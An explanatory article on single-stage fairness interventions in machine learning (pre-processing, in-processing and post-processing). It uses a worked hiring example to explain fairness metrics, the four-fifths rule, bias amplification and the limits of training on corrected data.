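# Single-stage fairness interventions in machine learning and the case for combining pre- and post-processing

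## What are the three places to intervene, and how is unfairness measured?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of automated decision systems that treat groups of people unequally. These systems help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or bail. Researchers compare groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. The field grew sharply after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had marked black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

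Developers have many methods for reducing such gaps. Most act at only one stage: the training data, the learning algorithm, or the finished model's outputs. Some argue that this is often not enough. A team may clean its data and still get a biased model from it, or adjust the outputs of a model that still makes worse predictions for one group. On this view, combining fixes at two or three stages is more likely to make the final decisions fair. Testing this claim requires clearly defining the stages and measuring unfairness.

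### One hiring model, from data to decision

Suppose a company receives more job applications than its recruiters can read. It has records of past applicants' education, experience, test scores and sex, along with a label for each applicant, in this case a recruiter's verdict on whether the person was suitable. A learning algorithm fits a model to these records by searching for the settings that minimize prediction errors. The model then gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the company shortlists everyone who scores above 0.5.

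Before training, the company can change the records by giving some more weight, altering labels, or transforming features such as the test score. This is called pre-processing, and it leaves the training algorithm unchanged. During training, the company can change what the algorithm optimises so that it penalises larger gaps between men and women. This is called in-processing. After training, the company can change the scores, the 0.5 threshold or the shortlist itself without changing the data or the model. This is called post-processing.

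A team's choice among these often depends on what it can access. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) point out in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* that pre-processing suits people who hold the training data but have no access to the model, while in-processing requires access to the model during training. Some in-processing methods work only for one type of model, such as decision trees. Post-processing needs neither the training data nor the training code, so a company that buys its screening model from a vendor can still use it. However, many post-processing methods need to know each applicant's group when the decision is made.

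Most research has focused on in-processing, which intervenes in the learner itself. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, report that a 2024 review by Hort and colleagues of 341 studies counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing. These figures add up to more than 341, so some publications fall under more than one stage. The classification records when a method acts but doesn't identify the source of the disparity.

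### The measures, from one table

Suppose the company tries its model on 100 men and 100 women whose labels it already has.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and shortlisted (true positives, TP) | 48 | 26 |
| Suitable but not shortlisted (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 14 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted (false positives, FP) | 16 | 6 |
| Unsuitable and not shortlisted (true negatives, TN) | 24 | 54 |
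| Total (n) | 100 | 100 |

All the common group measures come from these eight counts. In the next table each gap is the men's figure minus the women's.

| Quantity | Formula | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / n | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
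| Net error | (FP − FN) / n | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | 0.72 | 0.80 | −0.08 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose recorded label is positive, and the selection rate is the share to which the model gives the favourable decision. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the two groups' selection rates, here 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the advantaged group's, here 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.50. Some authors, including Waller and colleagues, invert this ratio, which gives the same model a disparate impact of 2.

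Unlike those two measures, the equal opportunity difference uses the label. It is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, which is 0.15 here, so a woman the recruiters had judged suitable was less likely to be shortlisted than a man they had judged suitable. Equalized odds is stricter and requires both the true and false positive rates to match across groups. In this model, neither rate matches. Studies often average the absolute values of the two gaps, which gives 0.225 here. Benítez-Peña and colleagues write the average with signed gaps, so a positive gap in one rate can cancel a negative gap in the other, and a reader needs to know which version a study has used.

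The gap in net error is the error bias. A false positive is a shortlist place that the label did not warrant, and a false negative is a place withheld from someone whose label did warrant it, so subtracting the second from the first shows whether a group gains or loses from the model's mistakes. Men gain four places per hundred and women lose eight. Because (FP − FN) / n is the same thing as the selection rate minus the base rate, the measures fit together exactly:

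demographic parity difference = base-rate gap + error bias, or 0.32 = 0.20 + 0.12.

The labels already contained 20 points of the 32-point gap in shortlisting, and the model's errors added the other 12. A model that made no errors would still produce a 20-point gap.

Accuracy is a poor guide to unfairness here. The model is right about 80 per cent of the women and only 72 per cent of the men, largely because it rejects most women and most women in the records have a negative label. Any measure that uses the labels also depends on the recruiters' judgement. If the recruiters habitually underrated women, which is a form of label bias, then some of the 60 women marked unsuitable were suitable, and the true positive rate does not count their rejection by the model as an error.

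### The 80% rule

The best-known cut-off for the disparate impact ratio comes from US employment practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and several other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures on 25 August 1978, according to the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. Under the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for a selection procedure that works to one group's disadvantage.

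The hiring model's ratio of 0.50 falls far short. With 64 men on the shortlist, the company would need to shortlist 52 women to pass, 20 more than it has. It could also pass by cutting the men from 64 to 40 and adding no women. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making one group worse off while no group gains. The ratio alone does not show which of the two routes the company took.

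The Washington State Department of Enterprise Services (2022) calls the rule a "rule of thumb". It explains that an employer whose test produces a ratio below 0.8 may still keep the test if evidence supports its validity, the pass mark is job-related and no equally valid test would do less harm. Under a caveat in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a ratio above 0.8 can also count as adverse impact. In small groups, the result can depend on one person. If a firm shortlists four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, but shortlisting one more woman would raise it to 1. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed cut-offs like this raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

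The rule's legal footing has weakened during 2026. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The federal personnel agency, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. In July, the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its own version, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The article stresses that the statute itself establishes liability for disparate impact, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still rely on it. The 0.8 threshold remains a convention in research papers regardless of what happens to the regulation.

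### Why the measures conflict

The 20-point difference in base rates does more than add to the selection gap. It makes some of the measures impossible to satisfy together. Write b for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. Then

selection rate = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b).

Now suppose the model meets equalized odds, so that TPR and FPR are the same for men and women. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

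demographic parity difference = (TPR − FPR) × (base rate of men − base rate of women).

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the model shortlists suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, so it is useless. Even a perfect model would fail the 80% rule in this example, because it would shortlist exactly the 60 suitable men and the 40 suitable women, giving a disparate impact ratio of 0.67.

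Equalizing selection rates can also leave error rates unequal. Suppose the company shortlists 50 people from each group as accurately as possible. It takes 50 of the 60 suitable men and no unsuitable ones. Among the women, it takes all 40 suitable applicants and fills the remaining places with ten unsuitable ones. Selection rates now match, but the true positive rates are 0.83 for men and 1 for women, and the false positive rates are 0 and 0.17. Equal opportunity is easier to combine with equal selection rates because it doesn't restrict false positives. With 50 places per group, the company could pick 48 suitable men and 32 suitable women, for a true positive rate of 0.80 in both groups, and fill the remaining places with two unsuitable men and eighteen unsuitable women. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much one trusts the labels used to classify those 20 applicants as unsuitable.

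Other measures are based on how often a favourable decision is correct. Benítez-Peña and colleagues list predictive parity as the usual form, which requires the share of shortlisted people who are suitable to be the same in every group. Unequal base rates can make these shares differ too. If both groups had a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.30, then 80 per cent of shortlisted men would be suitable but only 64 per cent of shortlisted women. In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica compared error rates, whereas the program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for black and white defendants. Both could be right about the numbers because base rates of recorded reoffending differed between the groups.

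A method that improves one measure of fairness can therefore worsen another, so a report that an intervention "improved fairness" means little unless the reader knows which measure improved.

### How the recurring methods work

**Pre-processing.** Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders developed, leaves every record as it is and changes only how much each one counts in training. Each combination of group A and label Y gets the weight

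w = P(A) P(Y) / P(A, Y).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose the company's training records match the proportions in the table above. Half the people are men, half are women, and half of all labels are positive, so the numerator is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Combination | Records | P(A, Y) | Weight | Weighted count |
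|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, suitable | 60 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Men, unsuitable | 40 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Women, suitable | 40 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Women, unsuitable | 60 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a base rate of 50 per cent. During training, a mistake about a suitable woman counts one and a half times as much as a mistake about a suitable man. The weighting doesn't change the features, so a disparity can still return through any that correlate closely with sex.

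Label massaging reaches the same balance by changing labels. A preliminary model ranks everyone, and the method then relabels the highest-ranked negative women as positive and the lowest-ranked positive men as negative, in equal numbers, until the base rates match. Here ten changes on each side are enough, and the total number of positive labels stays at 100. The method chooses people near the borderline on the assumption that their labels are the most likely to be wrong, or at least that changing them reduces accuracy the least.

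The disparate impact remover, from Feldman and colleagues, changes the features but not the labels. For a test score, it finds each person's rank within their own group and replaces the score with a common value for that rank, so a woman at the 70th percentile of women and a man at the 70th percentile of men get the same score. This preserves the order within each group, but the score on its own can no longer be used to tell men from women. A repair setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the values move.

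**In-processing.** The simplest approach adds a fairness penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × disparity.

The disparity term might be the squared gap between the average scores of men and women. Averages are convenient because they change smoothly as the model changes, whereas the number of people shortlisted changes in jumps. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and higher values allow more prediction error in exchange for a smaller gap. Training at many values of λ gives a series of models from which to trace a Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no alternative is better on fairness or accuracy without being worse on the other.

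Exponentiated gradient, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018, starts from a limit instead of a penalty, for example that selection rates may differ by no more than 0.02. It breaks the problem into a series of ordinary training runs. After each run, it checks where the current model breaks the limit and increases the weight on that violation by a multiplying factor, which gives the method its name. The next run weights its training examples accordingly. The result is a random mixture of the models from all the runs, so two identical applicants can get different answers.

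In **post-processing** with group-specific thresholds, the company keeps the model's scores and sets a separate cut-off for each group. If it lowers the cut-off for women from 0.5 until 32 of the 40 suitable women pass, the true positive rates match at 0.80, which satisfies equal opportunity. This also admits any unsuitable women who score between the new cut-off and 0.5. Equalized odds is harder to reach because a single cut-off determines both error rates, and the method Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 may have to choose at random between two cut-offs for some applicants. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also note that separate thresholds can equalise acceptance rates while giving different decisions to people who differ only in their group.

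Reject-option classification, from Kamiran and colleagues, changes only the decisions in doubtful cases. The company picks a band around the threshold, say from 0.4 to 0.6. Within the band, every woman is shortlisted and every man is rejected. The model's decisions stand for everyone else. Widening the band shifts more places from men to women and overrides more of the model's decisions.

### The benchmark datasets

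Most evidence about these methods comes from a few public datasets. Waller and colleagues collected 33 methods from 25 papers and found that 32 had been evaluated on the Adult dataset, 15 on German Credit and 9 on COMPAS. These totals are somewhat inflated because the search started from papers that used well-known fairness datasets, but Adult is still clearly the most common.

Adult holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data is more than thirty years old, the income threshold is arbitrary, and the models' predictions don't correspond to a decision that any employer or lender made. German Credit classifies 1,000 borrowers as good or bad risks. With a test set of only 300, a few people can noticeably change a group's rates. The dataset also records sex only in a code that combines it with marital status.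 The COMPAS data, from ProPublica's investigation, covers 7,214 defendants. Its label is meant to measure reoffending but is based on later arrests and charges, so heavier policing of one group can raise that group's base rate without any difference in behaviour.

Sharing datasets has not made the results comparable. Waller and colleagues could not rank the methods in their survey because the original papers used different fairness measures, models and data.

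## How do data and learning algorithms create disparities together?

The hiring model above turned a 20-point gap in base rates into a 32-point gap in shortlisting. The same base-rate gap can grow much more. Suppose the company's records contain nothing useful about applicants except their sex, so that every man has a 60 per cent chance of a positive label and every woman a 40 per cent chance. A well-trained model scores each man at 0.6 and each woman at 0.4, as the data support. With a threshold of 0.5, the company shortlists all 100 men and none of the women.

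This is also the most accurate rule available. If the company shortlists a share q of the men at random, the share of correct decisions about men is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q is 1. For women the same sum comes to 0.6 − 0.2q, which is highest when q is 0. An algorithm that pursues only accuracy therefore goes to both extremes. It is right about 60 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women, so a company that compared only accuracy would see no difference between the groups.

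The company could instead hold a lottery in which each applicant's score is their chance of a place. It would then shortlist about 60 men and 40 women, which matches the records, but accuracy would fall to 52 per cent. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) defines bias amplification as the difference between a trained model's bias and the bias in its training data. By that definition the lottery does not amplify bias, although women still get 20 fewer places per hundred. Removing amplification only reduces a model's disparity to the level in its data.

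How much the gap grows depends on the model's other inputs. Suppose the company adds a test that half of each group passes. Men who pass have an 85 per cent chance of a positive label, and men who fail have a 35 per cent chance. For women, the figures are 65 and 15 per cent. The base rates are still 60 and 40 per cent, but the 0.5 threshold now selects only the 50 men and 50 women who passed. Accuracy rises to 75 per cent in both groups, and the selection gap falls from 100 points to zero. The gap also depends on the threshold. Without the test, a threshold of 0.35 would have selected everybody and one of 0.65 nobody, leaving no gap in either case.

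### Proxies for a removed attribute

Deleting the column that records sex often does little to reduce the disparity, because other features carry the same information. Suppose 90 of the 100 women and 10 of the 100 men have a career break on their record, and that the break has no bearing on suitability. People with a break have an average chance of a positive label of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, and people without one have 0.58. The model now shortlists everyone without a break, 90 men and 10 women. Deleting the column has cut the gap in shortlisting rates from 100 percentage points to 80.

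A weaker proxy, such as a feature that 55 women and 45 men share, would by itself produce a gap of only 10 points. But a learner can combine dozens of weak proxies, and if they don't all measure the same thing, together they may identify sex almost as well as the deleted column did. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* (2021) points out, for example, that zip code, income and ethnicity are highly correlated in the United States. Some proxies are invisible to people. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which deep learning models identified patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, an ability their developers had neither programmed nor anticipated.

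The choice of learner affects how much of this information ends up in the predictions. *Translational Health Disparities Research in a Data-Rich World* (2019) reports a mortgage-lending comparison between a logit model, which adds up weighted features, and a more flexible machine-learning model. The flexible model reconstructed the association between race and default almost perfectly from borrowers' other characteristics, while the logit model did not.

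A model can select groups at equal rates and still use proxies for group membership. Ferrara describes models that favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the two effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second classifier to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second classifier does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

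### Small groups and a shared model

Most learners minimise the average error over all training records, so a group's influence depends on its size. For example, suppose 900 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority face a single pass mark on a test. The most accurate pass mark for the majority is 70. The minority took the test in a second language, and the most accurate pass mark for them is 60. Lowering the common mark to 60 would correct ten decisions about the minority but make 45 decisions about the majority wrong. The learner therefore keeps the mark at 70, and the minority's error rate is ten percentage points higher than it would be at 60.

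More minority records would not necessarily help. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) distinguishes three sources of disparity: model bias, where developers select the model that best represents the majority; model variance, where there is too little minority data for reliable estimates; and noise from unobserved variables. Extra data reduces variance, so the company could estimate more precisely that 60 is the right mark for the minority, but a model with only one pass mark could not use a separate mark for that group.

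The same thing happens in methods that use no labels. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, discusses k-means, a standard method for dividing data into a chosen number of clusters by minimising the total distance from each point to its cluster's centre. If the data contain one large, spread-out group and one small group some distance away, k-means with two clusters can place both centres inside the large group, because that gives the lowest total. Every member of the small group is then far from a centre. A modest change to the quantity being minimised gives each group its own centre. Stinson argues that maximising average accuracy is a choice, though developers often treat it as the obvious goal.

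Training one model on groups of equal size can still amplify disparities between them. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) define amplification as a larger difference in test error between groups when they share a model than when each has its own. Their baseline is therefore the separate models, not the gap in the data. They derived formulas for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, including a version that imitates neural networks of different sizes. They found that a shared model could amplify disparities between equal-sized groups even without misleading correlations, as long as the groups differed in how variable their features were and how those features related to the label. The effect was especially large when a model had more parameters than training examples and the number of features was close to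 the number of examples.

Sharing a model can also narrow a gap. In another test, Subramonian and colleagues used images of handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, and corrupted the labels of 5 per cent of the red digits and 25 per cent of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. A model trained on both did about equally well on each colour, because what it learned from the cleaner red labels also applied to the green digits. Pooling data tends to help when groups follow the same pattern and one has less accurate records. The theory covers linear models and roughly normally distributed data, so it is better evidence that these effects can occur than of their size in a deployed system.

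### Penalties, privacy and compression

Several routine techniques make a model simpler, safer or smaller at a cost that falls unevenly. Regularisation penalises large parameters to stop a model from fitting noise. Suppose a model starts from a common prediction and learns a correction b for each group by minimising the squared error plus a penalty λb². The solution is

b = n / (n + λ) × the group's true average deviation,

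where n is the number of people in the group. If both groups deviate by 10 points and λ is 100, a group of 1,000 gets a correction of 9.1 points and a group of 50 gets 3.3. The penalty is the same for both, but the small group has less data with which to outweigh it.

Weaker regularisation is not always fairer. In experiments by Subramonian and colleagues, the shared model's disparity was about equal to that of separate models when the penalty was strong or the training run was short. As the penalty weakened, the disparity grew in models with more parameters than training examples and generally shrank in models with fewer, so developers would have to search for the best setting. Some differences in error between groups also persisted however many parameters the model had.

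Differentially private training protects individuals by limiting how much any one record can change the model and by adding random noise to the model's updates. The noise obscures a small group's signal more than a large group's. For example, an error of five people in a count changes the estimated rate by half a percentage point for a group of 1,000 and by ten points for a group of 50. The limit on each record affects unusual people most, because their records would otherwise produce the largest corrections to the model. *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021) identifies private training and training length as two design choices that can change accuracy for underrepresented groups. Models usually learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping training early can leave the rare ones unlearned.

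Compression, which removes or rounds off parameters so that a model can run on a cheaper device, should also disadvantage small groups. If some parameters raise accuracy by 20 percentage points for a group that makes up 1 per cent of users, they add only 0.2 points to the average. A developer who removes the parameters that contribute least to average accuracy is therefore likely to discard them.

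### Ordinary data preparation

Before training, a team usually fills in missing values, drops unusable rows, rescales numbers and selects features. Few teams think of these steps as fairness decisions. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) examined them in 37 working pipelines on five datasets. They removed one step, reran the pipeline and recorded whose predictions changed. If the step moved more women than men from a favourable decision to an unfavourable one, it favoured men. When they could not remove a step, they compared it with a substitute.

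One of their examples used the German Credit data with two standard steps, one that compresses the features into a few combined variables and one that keeps only the highest-scoring features. Without either step, the rate of favourable predictions was 11.7 percentage points higher for men than for women. With both, it was half a point higher for women. The feature-selection step changed 3.6 per cent of men and 1.1 per cent of women from good risks to bad ones, so it helped close the gap by making both groups worse off. The dataset has few borrowers, so some of the shift could be due to chance.

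Filtering can change who is in the data. ProPublica's COMPAS analysis dropped defendants whose screening and arrest were more than 30 days apart. The pipeline's cleaning steps removed men more often than women, according to earlier work that Biswas and Rajan cite. In text data, developers often use blocklists to delete pages containing words they consider toxic. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that these lists remove a disproportionate amount of text from and about minority groups, including discussion of sexual health in LGBTQI+ communities.

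Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested RandAugment, a common preparation step that randomly distorts training images to make them more varied. Average performance rose on all seven of their datasets, and they recommend the technique as a way to improve fairness without harming any group. But the performance gap between groups narrowed on only two datasets and widened slightly on the other five, because the better-served group often gained more.

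### The same data with a different learner

The most direct evidence that learning algorithms contribute to disparities comes from experiments that hold the dataset fixed and vary the training. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) ran one for legal reasons in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. US law can hold a firm liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, so it matters whether retraining can produce one. They drew samples of 3,000 records from Adult, Folktables (a newer collection of census data) and US mortgage data. For each sample and type of model, they trained 5,000 models with the same randomised procedure.

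The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 per cent between the most and least unequal models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent, so in most cases a firm could choose a much less unequal model with almost no loss of accuracy. However, this spread is between the extremes of thousands of models, and each model used a new random split of the sample, so the training records also varied. Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders use. After the search had covered about 60 models, each additional one improved the result by only hundredths of a per cent.

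The order in which a model sees its training data can affect disparities. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ganesh, Chang, Strobel and Shokri describe 2023 research in which retraining a model with a different random seed dramatically changed its measured bias, and data order played a critical role. If a study trains each model only once, an apparent effect of an intervention may therefore be due to the random seed.

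Other experiments varied the optimiser, the procedure that uses a model's errors to update its parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one step size to every parameter, whereas RMSProp and Adam adjust each parameter's step according to the size of its recent updates. *Some Optimizers are More Equal* (2025) reports that RMSProp and Adam gave fairer results than SGD at similar accuracy. Its theoretical analysis finds that the choice of optimiser matters most when groups are severely imbalanced, and that RMSProp is more likely than SGD to reach a fairer solution. A plausible reason is that adjusting the steps keeps the majority's large and frequent updates from dominating.

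Tan and colleagues found that the best optimiser depended on the task. SGD was better for predicting wavy hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups, while Adam was better for detecting malignant skin conditions across lighter and darker skin. The choice of optimiser and the use of a pretrained starting point had consistent effects on fairness and accuracy. Batch size, the number of layers and the strength of one common form of regularisation mattered less. Pretraining changes the data as well as the learner, since a pretrained model carries over what it learned from other data. Most specialised fairness methods did not clearly beat an ordinary model that had been carefully tuned, so when a study tests a method against a poorly tuned baseline, tuning alone may account for the gains it reports.

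### Is bias a data problem?

Researchers have argued over this question in public. In June 2020, people circulated an image of a white man that a photo-sharpening program had produced from a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Stinson treats this as a common view among AI researchers, who tend to blame people or data and rarely the algorithm.

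Hooker rejects the idea that a model merely reflects its data, calling it a "surprisingly sticky belief" given the evidence against it. Hooker's objection is partly practical, because developers can fix a dataset by resampling or reweighting only if they know in advance which sensitive features cause the problem and have complete labels for protected attributes and every proxy. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021) agrees and adds that a perfectly balanced dataset is often impossible to obtain because databases about people reflect existing inequalities.

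Some of the disagreement is about what "algorithm" means. Stinson observes that one side often uses the word for mathematics alone, which cannot discriminate, and the other for a whole system in use, which can. Stinson uses it for a set of rules applied to a particular task, and gives an example that involves no training data. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned online pupils to classes alphabetically, then hired teachers too slowly to staff all the classes. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons to begin. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the disparity.

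The term "data" is just as hard to pin down. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, argue that calling data biased treats it as fixed, when it results from a long series of human decisions about what to record and how. They also object to blaming every problem on the data. *Biased Programmers?* (2020), which reports a field experiment, compares the biased-data explanation with one that blames the people who write the software, and concludes that both probably contribute. Stinson would separate these explanations, because where a bias arises in a system is a different question from who is responsible for it.

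The hiring example shows why both sides can point to good evidence. In the simplest version of the example, the gap was 100 points. If the company corrected the labels so that men and women had the same base rate, the gap would disappear, so the data seem responsible for all 100 points. If it left the labels alone and replaced the threshold with the lottery, the gap would fall to 20, so the decision rule seems responsible for 80. The two shares add up to 180 because the causes multiply each other's effects, and there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. LeCun was asking about the effect of changing only the data, and Hooker about the effect of changing only the model. Either change can alter the result. The experiments with fixed datasets do refute the stronger claim that a learner only reproduces disparities already in its data.

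### A cause at one stage and a remedy at another

A remedy can work at a different stage from the cause, so causes at several stages do not by themselves prove that a company needs remedies at several stages. Hooker argues that changing a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data, which would make it a sensible response even to some problems that began in the data.

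Changing the data can also correct a disparity that comes from the learner. In the pass-mark example, the learner set a mark that suited the majority because the minority was small. The company could keep the same learner and count each minority record five times. Correcting the ten wrong decisions about the minority would then count for 50, more than the 45 new mistakes about the majority, so the learner would lower the mark to 60. Alternatively, the company could keep the original model and give the minority a separate pass mark afterwards, if it knows applicants' groups and the law allows it. Either change alone corrects the ten decisions, but the separate mark does so without the 45 new mistakes. To justify a second intervention, the company would need to show that the best single one still leaves errors or disparities that the second can reduce.

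## Why can a model trained on corrected data still discriminate?

Pre-processing relies on the assumption that a model trained on data without a disparity will make predictions without one. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, call this plausible but point out that it had no guarantee. Nobody could say how likely it was to hold for a given dataset and classifier, or how large the remaining disparity might be. They show that even after a correction removes the whole gap from the training labels, predictions can still favour one group because the classifier's errors can favour that group.

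### The gap that the classifier adds

The original hiring model's 32-point gap in shortlisting was the sum of a 20-point gap in the labels and an error bias of 12 points. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same sum holds for any classifier on its training data:

gap in predictions = gap in training labels + error bias.

In each group, the model selects TP + FP people, while TP + FN people have positive labels, so the two totals differ by FP − FN. The difference between two groups' selection rates is therefore the difference between their positive-label rates plus the difference between their values of (FP − FN)/n, where n is the size of each group. A perfect label correction sets the first difference to zero, but the second depends on the classifier that the company then trains.

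Suppose the company has corrected its records so that 25 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women have positive labels. It trains a new classifier and counts the errors.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels | 25 | 25 |
| False positives | 8 | 2 |
| False negatives | 3 | 9 |
| Shortlisted | 30 | 18 |
| Net error | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The gap in the labels is zero, and the error bias is 0.05 − (−0.07) = 0.12. The model therefore shortlists 30 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women, a disparate impact ratio of 0.60. It makes 11 mistakes in each group, so it is equally accurate for both.

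A well-trained classifier can make these errors. Suppose the only useful feature is a test that 30 men and 18 women pass. Among those who pass, 22 men and 16 women have positive labels. Among those who fail, 3 men and 9 women do. For both sexes, most people who pass have a positive label and most who fail have a negative one, so the most accurate rule is to shortlist everyone who passes and reject everyone who fails, even if the model is given each applicant's sex. The company may have corrected the labels of some of the nine women who failed but have positive labels. A model that maximises accuracy still rejects them, because the other 73 women who failed have negative labels.

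Removing only the error bias is not enough either, because the model would still reproduce any gap in the labels. The two terms can also cancel. If the labels favour men by ten points and the errors favour women by ten, selection rates are equal. Zhang and colleagues therefore test the sum of the two terms rather than each one separately.

### From training records to new applicants

The identity describes the records that the company used for training, but the company cares about people who have not yet applied. Zhang and colleagues link the two with a probability bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

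|gap among new applicants| ≤ |gap in training labels + error bias| + t,

where t is a margin for sampling error. If the learner chooses from H candidate classifiers, and the training data contain n₁ men and n₂ women, n people in all, then

δ = 4H² × exp(−n₁n₂t² / n).

The exponential part comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent results is far from its expected value. The bound includes H² because the learner chooses its classifier using the data, so the classifier's results on those records are not independent, and the bound has to hold for every classifier the learner might have chosen. A second version covers infinite families of classifiers, using a measure of how flexible the family is.

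The bound assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the training records. Zhang and colleagues need further assumptions to call the gap discrimination. No attribute may cause itself, even indirectly, and the hidden influences on different attributes must be independent. Nothing else in the model may affect a person's sex, and the label may not affect any other attribute. The last assumption is that every causal effect of sex on the decision is discriminatory. Under these conditions, the causal effect of sex equals the ordinary difference in rates. A reader who thinks that some of the effect is legitimate, for example because it runs through relevant experience, would reject the last assumption. The bound on the gap would still hold, but the gap would no longer measure only discrimination.

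The bound gives a weak numerical guarantee. With 5,000 men, 5,000 women and a margin of 0.05, δ is about 0.0077 × H². Confidence is more than 99 per cent for a single classifier fixed in advance, but with 12 or more candidate classifiers, δ exceeds 1 and the bound provides no guarantee. A decision tree that can use ten yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers, and 95 per cent confidence would require about 2.3 million records. However, the formula covers the worst case. In the experiment described below, the average gap on the training records differed from the average gap in the whole population by less than 0.01.

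### Repaired features and unrepaired applicants

Correcting the labels does not change how well the training records match new applicants, because new applicants have no labels and the model uses the same kind of features as before. If the company also changes the features in the training records, those records no longer match the applicants the model is used on, so the guarantee no longer applies.

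Suppose men's and women's test scores are normally distributed with means of 70 and 60, and both have a standard deviation of 10. Feature repair moves both groups to a common distribution centred on 65. A model trained on the repaired scores might learn a pass mark of 65, which half of each group meets. When the model is applied to new applicants' raw scores, about 69 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women pass, a gap of 38 percentage points that was absent from the repaired data.

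The same thing happened with census data in a companion paper, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*. It measures how much of the effect of sex on income in the Adult dataset runs through marital status, which it treats as an unjustified basis for a decision. The effect was 0.175 in the original data. Feature repair reduced it to 0.050 in the training records, but two classifiers trained on those records produced effects of 0.167 and 0.168 on unmodified test records. A method that altered only the income labels reduced the effect to 0.049 in the training data and to 0.041 and 0.042 in predictions, with accuracy about one percentage point lower than with feature repair. By this measure, correcting the labels was enough without later adjustment, although a classifier trained on corrected labels can sometimes add a gap of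 its own.

Reweighing does not change any feature values, yet Zhang and colleagues class it with the methods that change more than the label. An example shows why. Suppose 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones pass a test, whatever their sex, and the model shortlists those who pass. In the reweighted training data, half of the men and half of the women are suitable, so half of each group passes. Among actual applicants, 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women are suitable, so 56 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women pass. The gap remains because the weights apply only to the training data, not to new applicants.

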